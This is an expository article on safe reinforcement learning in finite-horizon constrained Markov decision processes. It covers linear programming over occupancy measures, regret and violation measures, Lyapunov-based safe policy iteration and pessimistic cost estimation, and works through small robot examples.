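# Safe policy iteration with pessimistic cost estimates in finite-horizon constrained Markov decision processes

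## Learning under a limit on expected cost

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on a second score, the cost, which measures harm or the use of a scarce resource. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the standard reference on it is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists uses such as collision avoidance for cars and robots, compliance with legal rules in financial planning, and accounting for patients' conditions in health care. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) adds limiting the average power that a wireless transmitter radiates.

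The problem becomes much harder when the agent does not know beforehand how its environment responds, because it has to learn by trying actions that may do harm. One family of methods computes a new plan before every episode. The agent estimates the cost of each action from the data so far, deliberately overestimating it for actions it has seldom tried, and then runs the most rewarding policy whose overestimated cost is within the limit. These methods are easier to understand after considering an agent that already knows its environment fully, because a cost limit complicates ordinary planning even in that case.

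### The constrained problem

A finite-horizon CMDP has $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Every episode begins in the same state $s_1$. At step $h$, the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, earns a reward $r_h(s,a)$, incurs a cost $c_h(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities at each step depend only on the current state and action. They may change from one step to the next.

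A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ to each action, for every state and step. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a randomised policy may spread it. The value function of a policy is the reward it can still expect from a given state and step onwards:

$$V_{r,h}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=h}^{H} r_j(s_j,a_j)\;\Big|\;s_h=s\Big].$$

Replacing $r$ by $c$ gives the expected cost still to come. For a whole episode, counted from $s_1$ at the first step, the symbols shorten to $V_r^{\pi}$ and $V_c^{\pi}$. The constrained problem is then

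$$\max_{\pi}\;V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le C.$$

The number $C$ is the budget, the highest expected total cost that a policy may have in one episode. It lies between 0 and $H$, since no episode can cost more than $H$ and a larger budget would constrain nothing. Bura and colleagues call a policy safe if its expected cost in the true environment is at most $C$, and $\pi^*$ denotes the best of the safe policies. (Several papers in this field minimise an "objective cost" where others maximise a reward. A change of sign converts one into the other.)

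A two-step example shows most of what is unusual about this problem. At the first step, a robot can go slow, which earns 0.2 and carries no risk, or fast, which earns 1 and damages the robot with probability 0.4. The second step only records the cost, which is 1 if the robot is damaged and 0 otherwise. The budget for expected cost is 0.2. If the robot goes fast with probability $x$, its expected reward is $0.2+0.8x$ and its expected cost is $0.4x$.

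| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Safe for a budget of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.2 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast half the time | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| Always fast | 1 | 0.4 | No |

The budget allows $x$ up to 0.5, so the best policy randomizes equally between the problem's two deterministic policies and earns an expected reward of 0.6. Only the slow deterministic policy is safe on its own, so a designer who rules out randomization gets 0.2, a third of the best expected reward within the budget.

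### Why backward induction fails

Without a cost limit, an agent that knows the model can find its best policy by working backwards from the last step. The Bellman optimality equation, which Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give in its cost-minimising form, reads for rewards

$$V_h^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^{*}(s')\Big\},\qquad V_{H+1}^{*}=0.$$

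In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and best future value. The procedure needs little computation and always yields a deterministic policy. It relies on the fact that the best action in a state does not depend on the states the agent might have reached but did not.

That fact no longer holds under a budget on expected cost, because all the branches of an episode share the same budget. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives a clear example, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through it in numbers. The process in the example runs forever and uses averages over time instead of totals, but the same reasoning applies to finite horizons. From the starting state, the process moves with probability one half into a region where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad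 states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it moves to a state $y$, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action $a$ leads to a reward of 10 dollars per step. Action $b$ leads to 20 dollars per step, with 10 per cent of the time in bad states. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5 per cent.

An agent that begins at $y$ should take $b$, since 10 per cent is under the limit. But if an agent begins at the starting state and plans to take $b$ at $y$, it will spend $0.5\times(0.2+0.1)=15$ per cent of its time in bad states on average, which is over the limit, so it has to take $a$ at $y$ instead. The right action at $y$ therefore depends on a region the agent will never visit once it has reached $y$.

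Bura and colleagues state that, as a consequence, a CMDP has no Bellman equation. Chong and colleagues prove that, under their optimality conditions, the best policy remains optimal at every state it reaches if the constraint there is changed to the budget left over by the other branches. In Haviv's example, this tightens the limit at $y$ from 12.5 to 5 per cent, which rules out $b$. The result preserves the principle of optimality but is less useful as a procedure. The leftover budget at $y$ depends on what the optimal policy costs everywhere else, so a planner working backwards would need the solution to compute it.

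Backward induction also fails in the robot example because the best policy randomises between the two actions. It picks one action per state, so it returns "fast" if it ignores the budget and "slow" if it excludes every action that breaks the budget. Subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward does not solve this. Suppose the designer maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Going fast is then worth $1-0.4\lambda$ and going slow 0.2, so the robot always goes fast if $\lambda$ is below 2 and always goes slow if $\lambda$ is above 2. At $\lambda=2$ the two actions tie, so the best policy is optimal for this objective, but so is every other value of $x$, including the unsafe ones.

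The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses a similar two-state example, with discounted rewards, to argue against the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton's idea that a single reward signal can express any goal. Combining reward and cost with the optimal weight gives an ordinary decision problem, which always has a deterministic solution, so the combined reward is not enough when no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem. In the post's example, the best probability of staying put also depends on the distribution of starting states (it is one third for one distribution and eight ninths for another), whereas an unconstrained problem has a single policy that is best from every start.

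*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that using a randomised policy to control a website or a car raises questions of accountability. But requiring a deterministic policy can reduce reward, and it also creates a computational difficulty that doesn't arise when the agent may randomise. The post proves that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The proof builds a decision problem from a road map, where a deterministic policy meets the constraints only if it traces a tour that visits every town exactly once. Finding such a tour is known to be hard.

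### Occupancy measures and the linear program

It goes away through a change of variables. In place of the probabilities $\pi_h(a\mid s)$, consider how often a policy brings the agent to each situation:

$$q_h(s,a)=\Pr\big(s_h=s,\;a_h=a\mid \pi,P\big).$$

This is the occupancy measure of the policy. Since a state-action pair can occur at most once at a given step, it is also the expected number of visits to that pair at step $h$, which is how *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) introduces it. Expected reward and expected cost are plain weighted sums of these numbers:

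$$V_r^{\pi}=\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a),\qquad V_c^{\pi}=\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a).$$

The expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards at each step. At step $h$, the expected reward is the sum over state-action pairs of each pair's reward times the probability of visiting it. Expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in the visit probabilities. They are generally not linear in the policy itself, because the probability of reaching a late state depends on products of the action probabilities at all earlier steps.

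Which tables of numbers $q$ can a policy actually produce? Exactly those in which probability is neither created nor lost on the way: whatever arrives in a state at step $h$ must leave it through some action at step $h$. With this condition the whole constrained problem becomes a linear program, that is, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Efroni and colleagues write it out for the finite-horizon case. With rewards it is

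$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q}\quad &\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad &\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le C,\\
&\sum_{a}q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } h=2,\dots,H,\\
&\sum_{a}q_1(s,a)=1\text{ if }s=s_1\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise},\\
&q_h(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } s,a,h.
\end{aligned}
$$

The program has $HSA$ unknowns, $HS$ flow equations and a single line for the budget. Standard software solves it in time polynomial in those numbers. Nobody has to add the condition that the probabilities at each step sum to 1, since it follows from the flow equations. Once the solver has found the best $q$, the policy comes out by division:

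$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_b q_h(s,b)}.$$

In a state that the agent never reaches at that step the denominator is zero, and any choice of action will do.

For the robot, let $x$ be the entry for "start, fast" at the first step, so the entry for "start, slow" is $1-x$. By the flow equations, the robot is in the damaged state at the second step with probability $0.4x$ and in the intact state with probability $1-0.4x$. Maximizing the objective $x+0.2(1-x)$ under the budget constraint $0.4x\le 0.2$ gives $x=0.5$ and a value of 0.6. Dividing 0.5 by the total of 1 at the start gives the probability of choosing fast, which is 0.5, as with the fair coin.

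The set of possible occupancy measures is convex, so any weighted average of two policies' tables is the table of some policy. If one policy's expected cost is below the budget and another's is above it, some weighted average of their tables gives a policy whose expected cost equals the budget. Its expected reward is the same weighted average of their expected rewards.

The other property limits how much randomness the agent needs. A linear program with a solution has one at a corner of its feasible region, and a corner has no more nonzero entries than there are constraints involving those entries. Every state that the agent reaches at a given step contributes one flow equation and needs at least one nonzero entry. The budget adds one constraint and so allows at most one extra nonzero entry, which means the agent has to randomise in at most one state at one step. *Randomized and Past-Dependent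 Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the counterpart for long-run averages, where $K$ constraints never require randomisation in more than $K$ states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar count for discounted rewards. The worry about accountability is therefore smaller with a single budget, because an optimal policy can be deterministic except for at most one random choice.

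### Regret, and how to count violations

In the learning problem, the agent no longer knows the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs. It acts for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Before episode $k$, it fixes a policy $\pi_k$ based on what it observed in earlier episodes. It then runs that policy and records the states, actions, rewards and costs, though the recorded rewards and costs may be noisy. The agent has no simulator, so it has to run a policy in the real environment to collect data from it.

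Regret measures what the learning costs in reward:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

An agent that never improves has regret proportional to $K$. The aim is sublinear regret, typically of order $\sqrt{K}$, because the average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. However, an agent can also have low regret because it violates the cost limit. A robot that always goes fast earns 1 per episode while the best safe policy earns 0.6, so its regret is $-0.4$ per episode even though it is unsafe. Regret is therefore informative only alongside a measure of constraint violation, and the literature uses several.

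Cumulative violation adds up the excess cost of all episodes, $\sum_k (V_c^{\pi_k}-C)$. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use this sum and count it as zero if it comes out negative. An episode under budget makes up for one over budget. Strong violation counts only the excesses:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\;V_c^{\pi_k}-C\}.$$

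Yu and colleagues call this hard violation. The strictest standard, zero violation, requires $V_c^{\pi_k}\le C$ in every single episode.

Let the robot go fast throughout the first episode and slow throughout the second.

| | Expected cost | Excess over 0.2 | Counted as strong violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1, fast | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Episode 2, slow | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
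| Total | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The cumulative violation and the regret are both zero. If the robot keeps alternating in this way, both return to zero after every even number of episodes, as they would if it had mastered the task, but its strong violation grows without bound, by 0.1 per episode on average. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern and gives the example of a vehicle on a track. If the vehicle crashes into a wall in one episode, driving with exaggerated care in the next does not undo the crash.

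Over two episodes, the alternating robot and the approved one have the same expected number of incidents, 0.4. The strong measure distinguishes them because it applies the limit to each episode separately. This matters if every episode carries a different passenger, since the alternating schedule exposes the first to twice the permitted risk in order to lower the second's, while the coin gives both the same risk before it is tossed. Where only the total matters, as with fuel drawn from one tank, cumulative violation may be the better measure.

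The distinction also matters for algorithms. Primal-dual methods, which gradually adjust a Lagrange multiplier on the cost instead of solving a linear program, tend to alternate between policies that exceed the cost limit and policies that are too cautious. Müller and colleagues attribute the cancellations to these swings, which also appear in practice, rather than to a weakness in the proofs. Efroni and colleagues bounded strong violation at order $\sqrt{K}$ for their methods based on linear programs, but could bound only cumulative violation for their primal-dual ones. The first primal-dual method with both a sublinear bound on strong violation and an efficient implementation came from Müller and colleagues in 2024. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that this method's bound grows like $K^{0.93}$, which is barely better than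 no learning at all for realistic numbers of episodes.

Even with a strong violation of order $\sqrt{K}$, some episodes are unsafe, and their number may grow as long as learning continues. Yu and colleagues consider that unacceptable where one violation can do substantial harm. Zero violation removes this problem. It also prevents cancellation in the regret, because no safe policy can beat $\pi^*$ and so no term is negative. However, it requires the extra assumption that the agent knows a safe baseline policy from the outset (for the robot, going slow), since an agent without data cannot otherwise tell which policies are safe.

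### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues state the zero-violation requirement as

$$\Pr\big(V_c^{\pi_k}\le C\ \text{ for all } k=1,\dots,K\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that the designer picks. Chance enters this formula in two places, and it is easy to run them together.

The outer probability concerns the data, since an agent that learns from unlucky samples can form a wrong picture of its environment. The methods guard against this with a confidence set, a collection of models that contains the true one with high probability. With $\delta=0.05$, a complete learning run of $K$ episodes has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing no unsafe policy. This covers all the episodes jointly, so it is much stronger than a 95 per cent guarantee for each episode separately. It does not limit how badly things may go in the remaining runs.

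$V_c^{\pi_k}$ is the expected cost of an episode, averaged over the agent's random choice of actions and the environment's random responses. A policy can therefore count as safe even if a single episode has a cost far above the budget. The robot's best policy has an expected cost of exactly 0.2, which equals the budget, so it has zero violation. It still damages the robot in one episode out of five on average, and each of those episodes has a cost of 1, five times the budget. The chance of at least one such incident in ten episodes is $1-0.8^{10}$, about 89 per cent.

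The protection the budget gives therefore depends on how the designer scores harm. If an episode costs 1 when an accident happens and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of an accident, so the budget limits that probability. A designer who can tolerate damage in one episode out of a hundred would set $C=0.01$. The robot may then go fast only 2.5 per cent of the time, and its best reward falls from 0.6 to 0.22. If costs build up over the steps, the budget limits the probability of harm less directly. Because costs are never negative, an episode still costs $t$ or more with probability at most $C/t$, by Markov's inequality, but an episode can in principle cost up to $H$.

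Some researchers have questioned whether an expectation is the right thing to limit. Haviv observed that constraints on the realised path of the process, rather than its average over all possible paths, avoid the conflict at state $y$, because an agent that has reached $y$ no longer has to compensate for costs in a region it will never enter. The learning literature still uses expected cost largely because it is linear in the occupancy measure, so the agent can solve its problem again before every episode.

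## Policy iteration that stays within the cost limit when the model is known

The linear program over occupancy measures solves a known CMDP in one computation. Another approach starts from a safe policy and improves it in rounds, so the agent has a usable policy whenever the process stops. However, standard policy improvement does not account for the cost limit.

### How a greedy step breaks the budget

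Policy iteration, which goes back to Ronald Howard's work of 1960, alternates between two steps. The evaluation step computes the action values of the current policy,

$$Q_{r,h}^{\pi}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{r,h+1}^{\pi}(s'),$$

which give the expected reward of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. The improvement step is greedy: in every state, the new policy takes the action with the highest value. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, recall that with exact values the policies never get worse and reach an optimal one after finitely many rounds. With a fixed horizon, $H$ rounds are enough, because each round makes one more step optimal, counting from the end.

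As an example, a courier robot has episodes of two steps. At the first step, it moves onto a paved road or a gravel road with equal probability. At the second step, it chooses its speed. Going slow has zero reward and zero cost. Going fast has a reward of 1 on the paved road and 0.5 on gravel, with an expected cost of 0.4 on either. The limit on the expected cost of an episode is 0.2.

Suppose the robot's initial policy is to always go slow. Fast has the higher action value on both roads, so the greedy step switches both to fast at once, and the expected cost rises from 0 to 0.4, twice the budget. Checking each change separately would not prevent this, because going fast on only one road has an expected cost of $0.5\times0.4=0.2$, which is within the budget. The best safe policy is to go fast on the paved road and slow on gravel, which gives an expected reward of 0.5.

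### The Lyapunov method

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) gives each state its own cost limit, chosen so that together the limits keep the policy within the overall cost limit. The method bounds the cost the agent may still incur with a Lyapunov function, which control theory uses to track the energy a system loses over time.

In the original formulation, an episode ends when the process reaches a terminal state, at a random time with a known upper bound. A fixed horizon is the special case in which the state includes the step number and every episode ends after step $H$. The version below uses this special case and maximises reward instead of minimising an objective cost.

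Round $k$ begins with a safe policy $\pi_k$. (The first one can be the policy with the lowest possible expected cost, which ordinary backward induction finds when the model is known.) Evaluating it gives its action values for reward, its expected cost and its unused budget $D_k=C-V_c^{\pi_k}$. The next step spreads this unused budget over the states as an auxiliary cost $\varepsilon_h(s)\ge 0$, subject to

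$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_k}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h(s_h)\Big]\le D_k .$$

The bound on future cost is what $\pi_k$ would cost from each state onwards if the agent also had to pay the auxiliary cost:

$$L_h(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi_k}\Big[\sum_{j=h}^{H}\big(c_j(s_j,a_j)+\varepsilon_j(s_j)\big)\;\Big|\;s_h=s\Big],\qquad L_{H+1}=0.$$

By construction, $L_1(s_1)\le V_c^{\pi_k}+D_k=C$. Finally, in every state and at every step, the new policy chooses its action probabilities to solve

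$$\max_{\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}\ \sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\,Q_{r,h}^{\pi_k}(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\Big[c_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)L_{h+1}(s')\Big]\le L_h(s).$$

This is the greedy step with the added condition that the immediate cost plus the bound at the next state must not exceed the bound at the current state. Each of these problems is a linear program with $A$ unknowns and has an optimal solution that mixes at most two actions.

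Every policy produced in this way is safe. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode and shows that the new policy's expected future cost is at most $L_h(s)$ in every state. After the last step, both are zero. If the claim holds at step $h+1$, then

$$V_{c,h}^{\pi_{k+1}}(s)=\sum_a\pi_{k+1,h}(a\mid s)\Big[c_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)V_{c,h+1}^{\pi_{k+1}}(s')\Big]\le L_h(s),$$

because replacing $V_{c,h+1}^{\pi_{k+1}}$ by the larger $L_{h+1}$ can only increase the middle expression, and the condition in the improvement step keeps the result at or below $L_h(s)$. At the starting state this gives $V_c^{\pi_{k+1}}\le L_1(s_1)\le C$.

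The expected reward also never falls. The old policy meets the condition in every state, since its left-hand side equals $L_h(s)-\varepsilon_h(s)$. It is therefore one of the candidates, and the winning candidate does at least as well:

$$\sum_a\pi_{k+1,h}(a\mid s)\,Q_{r,h}^{\pi_k}(s,a)\ \ge\ V_{r,h}^{\pi_k}(s).$$

Following $\pi_{k+1}$ for a single step and then returning to $\pi_k$ thus does not lower the expected reward from any state. So if $\pi_{k+1}$ is at least as good as $\pi_k$ from step $h+1$ onwards, it is also at least as good from step $h$ onwards. Working backwards again from the last step gives $V_r^{\pi_{k+1}}\ge V_r^{\pi_k}$. Since the expected rewards cannot exceed $H$, they converge. The policies themselves might keep switching between equally good alternatives. To prove that they converge too, Chow and colleagues add regularising terms that make each solution unique.

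For the courier robot, suppose every state at every step gets the same auxiliary cost, $D_k/H$. In the first round this is 0.1, so the bound on each road is also 0.1. Going fast with probability $x$ has an expected cost of $0.4x$, so $x$ can be at most 0.25.

| Round | Probability of going fast, on either road | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.188 |
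| 2 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.175 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.375 |

Each round uses only half of the remaining budget, because the other half goes to the first step, where the robot has nothing to decide. Chow and colleagues compare their method with a simpler safeguard, which divides the budget equally among the steps at the start and never changes the division. For this robot, the simpler safeguard would allow a cost of 0.1 at the second step and stop at the result of round 1.

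### When the limit is optimal

The courier robot's reward converges to 0.375, three quarters of the 0.5 that the best safe policy earns. By then the robot has used the entire budget, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and each road keeps its current allowance of 0.2. Moving the gravel road's allowance to the paved road would raise the reward without increasing the cost, but the improvement step cannot do this because it treats each road separately. A robot that starts with a policy of going fast on gravel and slow on the paved road has no unused budget, so its reward stays at 0.25. The Lyapunov method can work state by state only because it fixes how the branches divide their shared budget.

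How the method spreads the unused budget can therefore determine which policy it reaches. Chow and colleagues choose the auxiliary cost with the largest total over all states, since larger values admit more policies. This puts all the auxiliary cost on the state that the current policy visits least, where each unit uses up the least expected budget. From the always-slow start, the two roads tie for least visited, and the rule doesn't break the tie because it ignores reward. If the solver picks the paved road, that road's allowance becomes 0.4 and the robot reaches the best safe policy in one round. If the solver picks gravel, the robot gets stuck at 0.25.

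Chow and colleagues do prove optimality under a condition. They show that a particular auxiliary cost, proportional to the distance between the starting policy and an optimal one, admits an optimal policy if that distance is small enough. The distance in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. For a horizon of $H$ and costs between 0 and 1, the largest distance $\delta$ over all states has to satisfy

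$$\delta\le\min\Big\{\frac{D}{2H^2},\ \frac{1}{2H}\cdot\frac{H-\bar V}{H+\bar V}\Big\},$$

where $D$ is the starting policy's slack and $\bar V$ is the highest expected future cost of any policy from any state. With 100 steps and a slack of 10, the first term alone requires the policies to differ by at most 0.0005 in every state. Checking the condition also takes a good estimate of the distance to a policy that the planner has yet to find, as the paper acknowledges.

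The condition is even narrower than it appears from these numbers, because it can hold only when the cost limit does not lower the best achievable reward or the starting policy is already optimal. If two policies differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, their expected costs differ by at most $H^2\delta$, because at each of $H$ steps the difference in action probabilities can change the expected cost by at most $H\delta$. Under the condition, the optimal policy therefore uses at most half of the starting policy's slack. If that leaves some of the budget unused and the limit does lower the best achievable reward, mixing in a little of the unconstrained optimum would earn more reward and still be safe, so the policy could not have been optimal. When a designer has to trade reward against cost, the method therefore guarantees safety and steady improvement but not the best safe policy.

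Chow and colleagues say that their algorithms lack optimality guarantees but report that the results are often near-optimal in practice. They tested the method on a grid of 625 cells, where a vehicle must reach a destination quickly while limiting how often it drives over obstacles. Safe policy iteration stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density. The simpler safeguards also stayed within the limit but barely improved on the cautious starting policy. Lagrange-multiplier methods came close to the optimum but began to break the limit as obstacles became denser.

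The exact linear program has neither problem on a grid of this size. The reason to iterate is computational. By the paper's estimate, the time to solve the full program grows with the cube of the number of states, while the time for a round of safe policy iteration grows with the square. Neural networks can also replace the value tables when there are too many states to list.

### Limits that hold at every step

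The trade-offs between branches disappear if the constraint applies to each state separately. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a constraint to hold at every step, forever, in a deterministic environment. For example, a car must never touch a wall. If it is approaching the wall too fast to brake in time, its state is infeasible even before it hits the wall.

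A policy's feasible region is the set of states from which the policy never leads to a violation. The algorithm evaluates the current policy's reward, identifies the policy's feasible region, and then improves the policy differently inside and outside that region. To find the region, it can use the function $\gamma^{N(s)}$, where $\gamma<1$ is the discount factor and $N(s)$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to the first violation. This function is zero exactly on the feasible region.

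Inside the region, the new policy takes the most rewarding action among those that keep the next state inside. The current policy's action is always one of these, so the reward cannot fall, by the same argument as in the Lyapunov method. Outside the region, the new policy ignores reward and postpones the violation as long as possible. A state outside the region joins it if the state meets the constraint and some action leads from it directly into the region. The region can therefore grow but never shrink.

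Yang and colleagues prove that the region converges to the largest one any policy can have. They also bound how far the policy's reward after $k$ rounds falls short of that of the best policy that never leaves the starting region. This shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^k$. Any later round can count as the start, so the comparison policy improves as the region grows. With finitely many states and actions, the algorithm reaches a fully optimal policy after finitely many rounds.

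This result is stronger than the Lyapunov method's, and the algorithm doesn't need an initial safe policy. But an episode that starts outside the current region will end in a violation, so the intermediate policies are safe only from some states. The per-step constraint also rules out even tolerable risk. Under it, the courier robot couldn't go fast on any road where damage is possible, and the theory doesn't cover random damage anyway.

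### Three uses of "safe policy iteration"

For Chow and colleagues, "safe" means that every policy along the way stays within the cost budget. The phrase "safe policy iteration" is older than their paper and originally concerned reward, not costs. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) considers an agent that has only estimates of its action values. A greedy step can then lower the expected reward, and successive policies may oscillate instead of improving. The paper's algorithms take a step only if they can guarantee that the reward will rise, and stop otherwise.

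Metelli and colleagues, who extend this work, mix the current policy with a more promising target policy, giving the target a weight of $\alpha$. The guaranteed gain in reward has the form $a\alpha-b\alpha^2$. The coefficient $a$ measures the target's expected advantage over the current policy. The coefficient $b$ grows with the difference between the two policies, because the current policy's values are a less accurate guide to a policy that visits different states. The guaranteed gain is largest at $\alpha=a/(2b)$, where it equals $a^2/(4b)$. If $a/(2b)$ exceeds 1, the best weight is 1.

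*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) traces the idea of mixing to the conservative policy iteration of Kakade and Langford (2002). The later bounds are tighter and so allow larger steps. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) extends such guarantees from tables of values to general function approximation. None of these bounds includes a cost limit, so for the courier robot the procedure would move towards going fast on both roads and classify each step as safe.

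"Safe policy improvement" has a similar meaning. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use it to mean training a policy from a fixed dataset so that it performs at least as well as the policy that collected the data.

The name also fits learning methods that solve for a new policy before every episode as data arrive. They are designed to stay within the cost budget, as the Lyapunov method is, but they do not guarantee that the reward rises from one episode to the next. The proof of steady improvement relies on exact action values, which a learning agent lacks, and the agent has to try actions that may yield little reward. However, because these methods solve the whole problem afresh, they are not tied to how the previous policy divided the budget. For example, once the courier robot has learned the rewards on the two roads,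 it can shift all its risk to the paved one.

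## From data to a pessimistic estimate of cost

Exact planning, whether by linear program or by policy iteration, requires the transition probabilities, but a learning agent must estimate them from its records. Suppose the robot that chooses between going slow and going fast does not know that a fast trip damages it with probability 0.4, and has recorded damage in 34 of 100 fast trips. If it planned as though the true probability were 0.34, it would conclude that the budget of 0.2 allows it to go fast with probability $0.2/0.34=0.588$. The true expected cost of that policy is $0.588\times0.4=0.235$, which is over the budget.

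This kind of error is common. Any count below 40 makes fast trips look safer than they are, and the chance of such a count is about 46 per cent. More trips would make the excess smaller, but the estimate would still be too low almost half the time.

The robot can protect itself by planning with an estimate of the damage probability that is very likely too high. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.34 plus or minus 0.136, where 0.136 is the interval's radius.

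| Damage probability used for planning | Probability of going fast | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.204, lower end of the interval | 0.979 | 0.392 |
| 0.340, the estimate itself | 0.588 | 0.235 |
| 0.400, the true value | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 0.476, upper end of the interval | 0.420 | 0.168 |

Learning methods without a cost limit often plan with the most favourable model that fits the data, because this draws the agent towards actions it has rarely tried. Bura and colleagues warn that a policy chosen this way can meet the budget in the favourable model but exceed it in the real environment, as in the first row. The upper end keeps the robot within the budget, but its expected reward is 0.536 instead of the 0.6 it could earn if it knew the true probability.

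Liu and colleagues combined optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, an idea they took from earlier work on constrained bandits. A bandit is a decision problem with one state and one step, so no action affects what the agent faces later. Overestimating the cost of each action is therefore enough for safety. The robot's problem would be a bandit if the designer counted the damage immediately, as a random cost of going fast.

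C-UCRL, an algorithm from 2020, applied a similar approach to problems with many states. According to Liu and colleagues, it meets its constraints with high probability throughout learning, but the constraints apply to long-run averages instead of episodes, and it assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. That assumption removes most of the difficulty, because the agent can calculate how often a policy visits each state and use upper bounds on the individual costs to get an upper bound on the policy's expected total cost. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities also has to estimate them and allow for errors in the estimates.

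### Estimates and their radii

Let $n_h(s,a)$ be the number of earlier episodes in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $m_h(s,a,s')$ the number of those in which it then moved to $s'$. The natural estimates are frequencies and averages:

$$\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{m_h(s,a,s')}{\max\{1,n_h(s,a)\}},\qquad \hat c_h(s,a)=\frac{\text{sum of the costs observed at }(s,a,h)}{\max\{1,n_h(s,a)\}}.$$

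Hoeffding's inequality covers the costs. For the average $\hat\mu$ of $n$ independent observations between 0 and 1 with expected value $\mu$,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, which equals the robot's 0.136 when $n=100$. Halving the radius takes four times as much data.

Yu and colleagues allow noisy cost readings that can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, provided the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1/2. Their radius is

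$$b_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\max\{1,n_h(s,a)\}}},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{HSAK}{\delta}.$$

The product $HSAK$ appears because the agent relies on many such intervals.

Hoeffding's inequality also works for transition probabilities, but the radius it gives ignores how likely the transition is. Whether a 1 per cent event happens varies much less from trial to trial than a coin toss, with a variance of 0.0099 against 0.25. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, takes advantage of this by estimating the variance from the same data. Bura and colleagues use it to obtain the radius

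$$\beta_h(s'\mid s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{4\,\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big(1-\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big)L}{n}}+\frac{14L}{3n},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2SAHK}{\delta},$$

where $n$ stands for $\max\{1,n_h(s,a)\}$. The first term scales with the estimated standard deviation. The second allows for errors in the variance estimate and shrinks faster as data accumulate.

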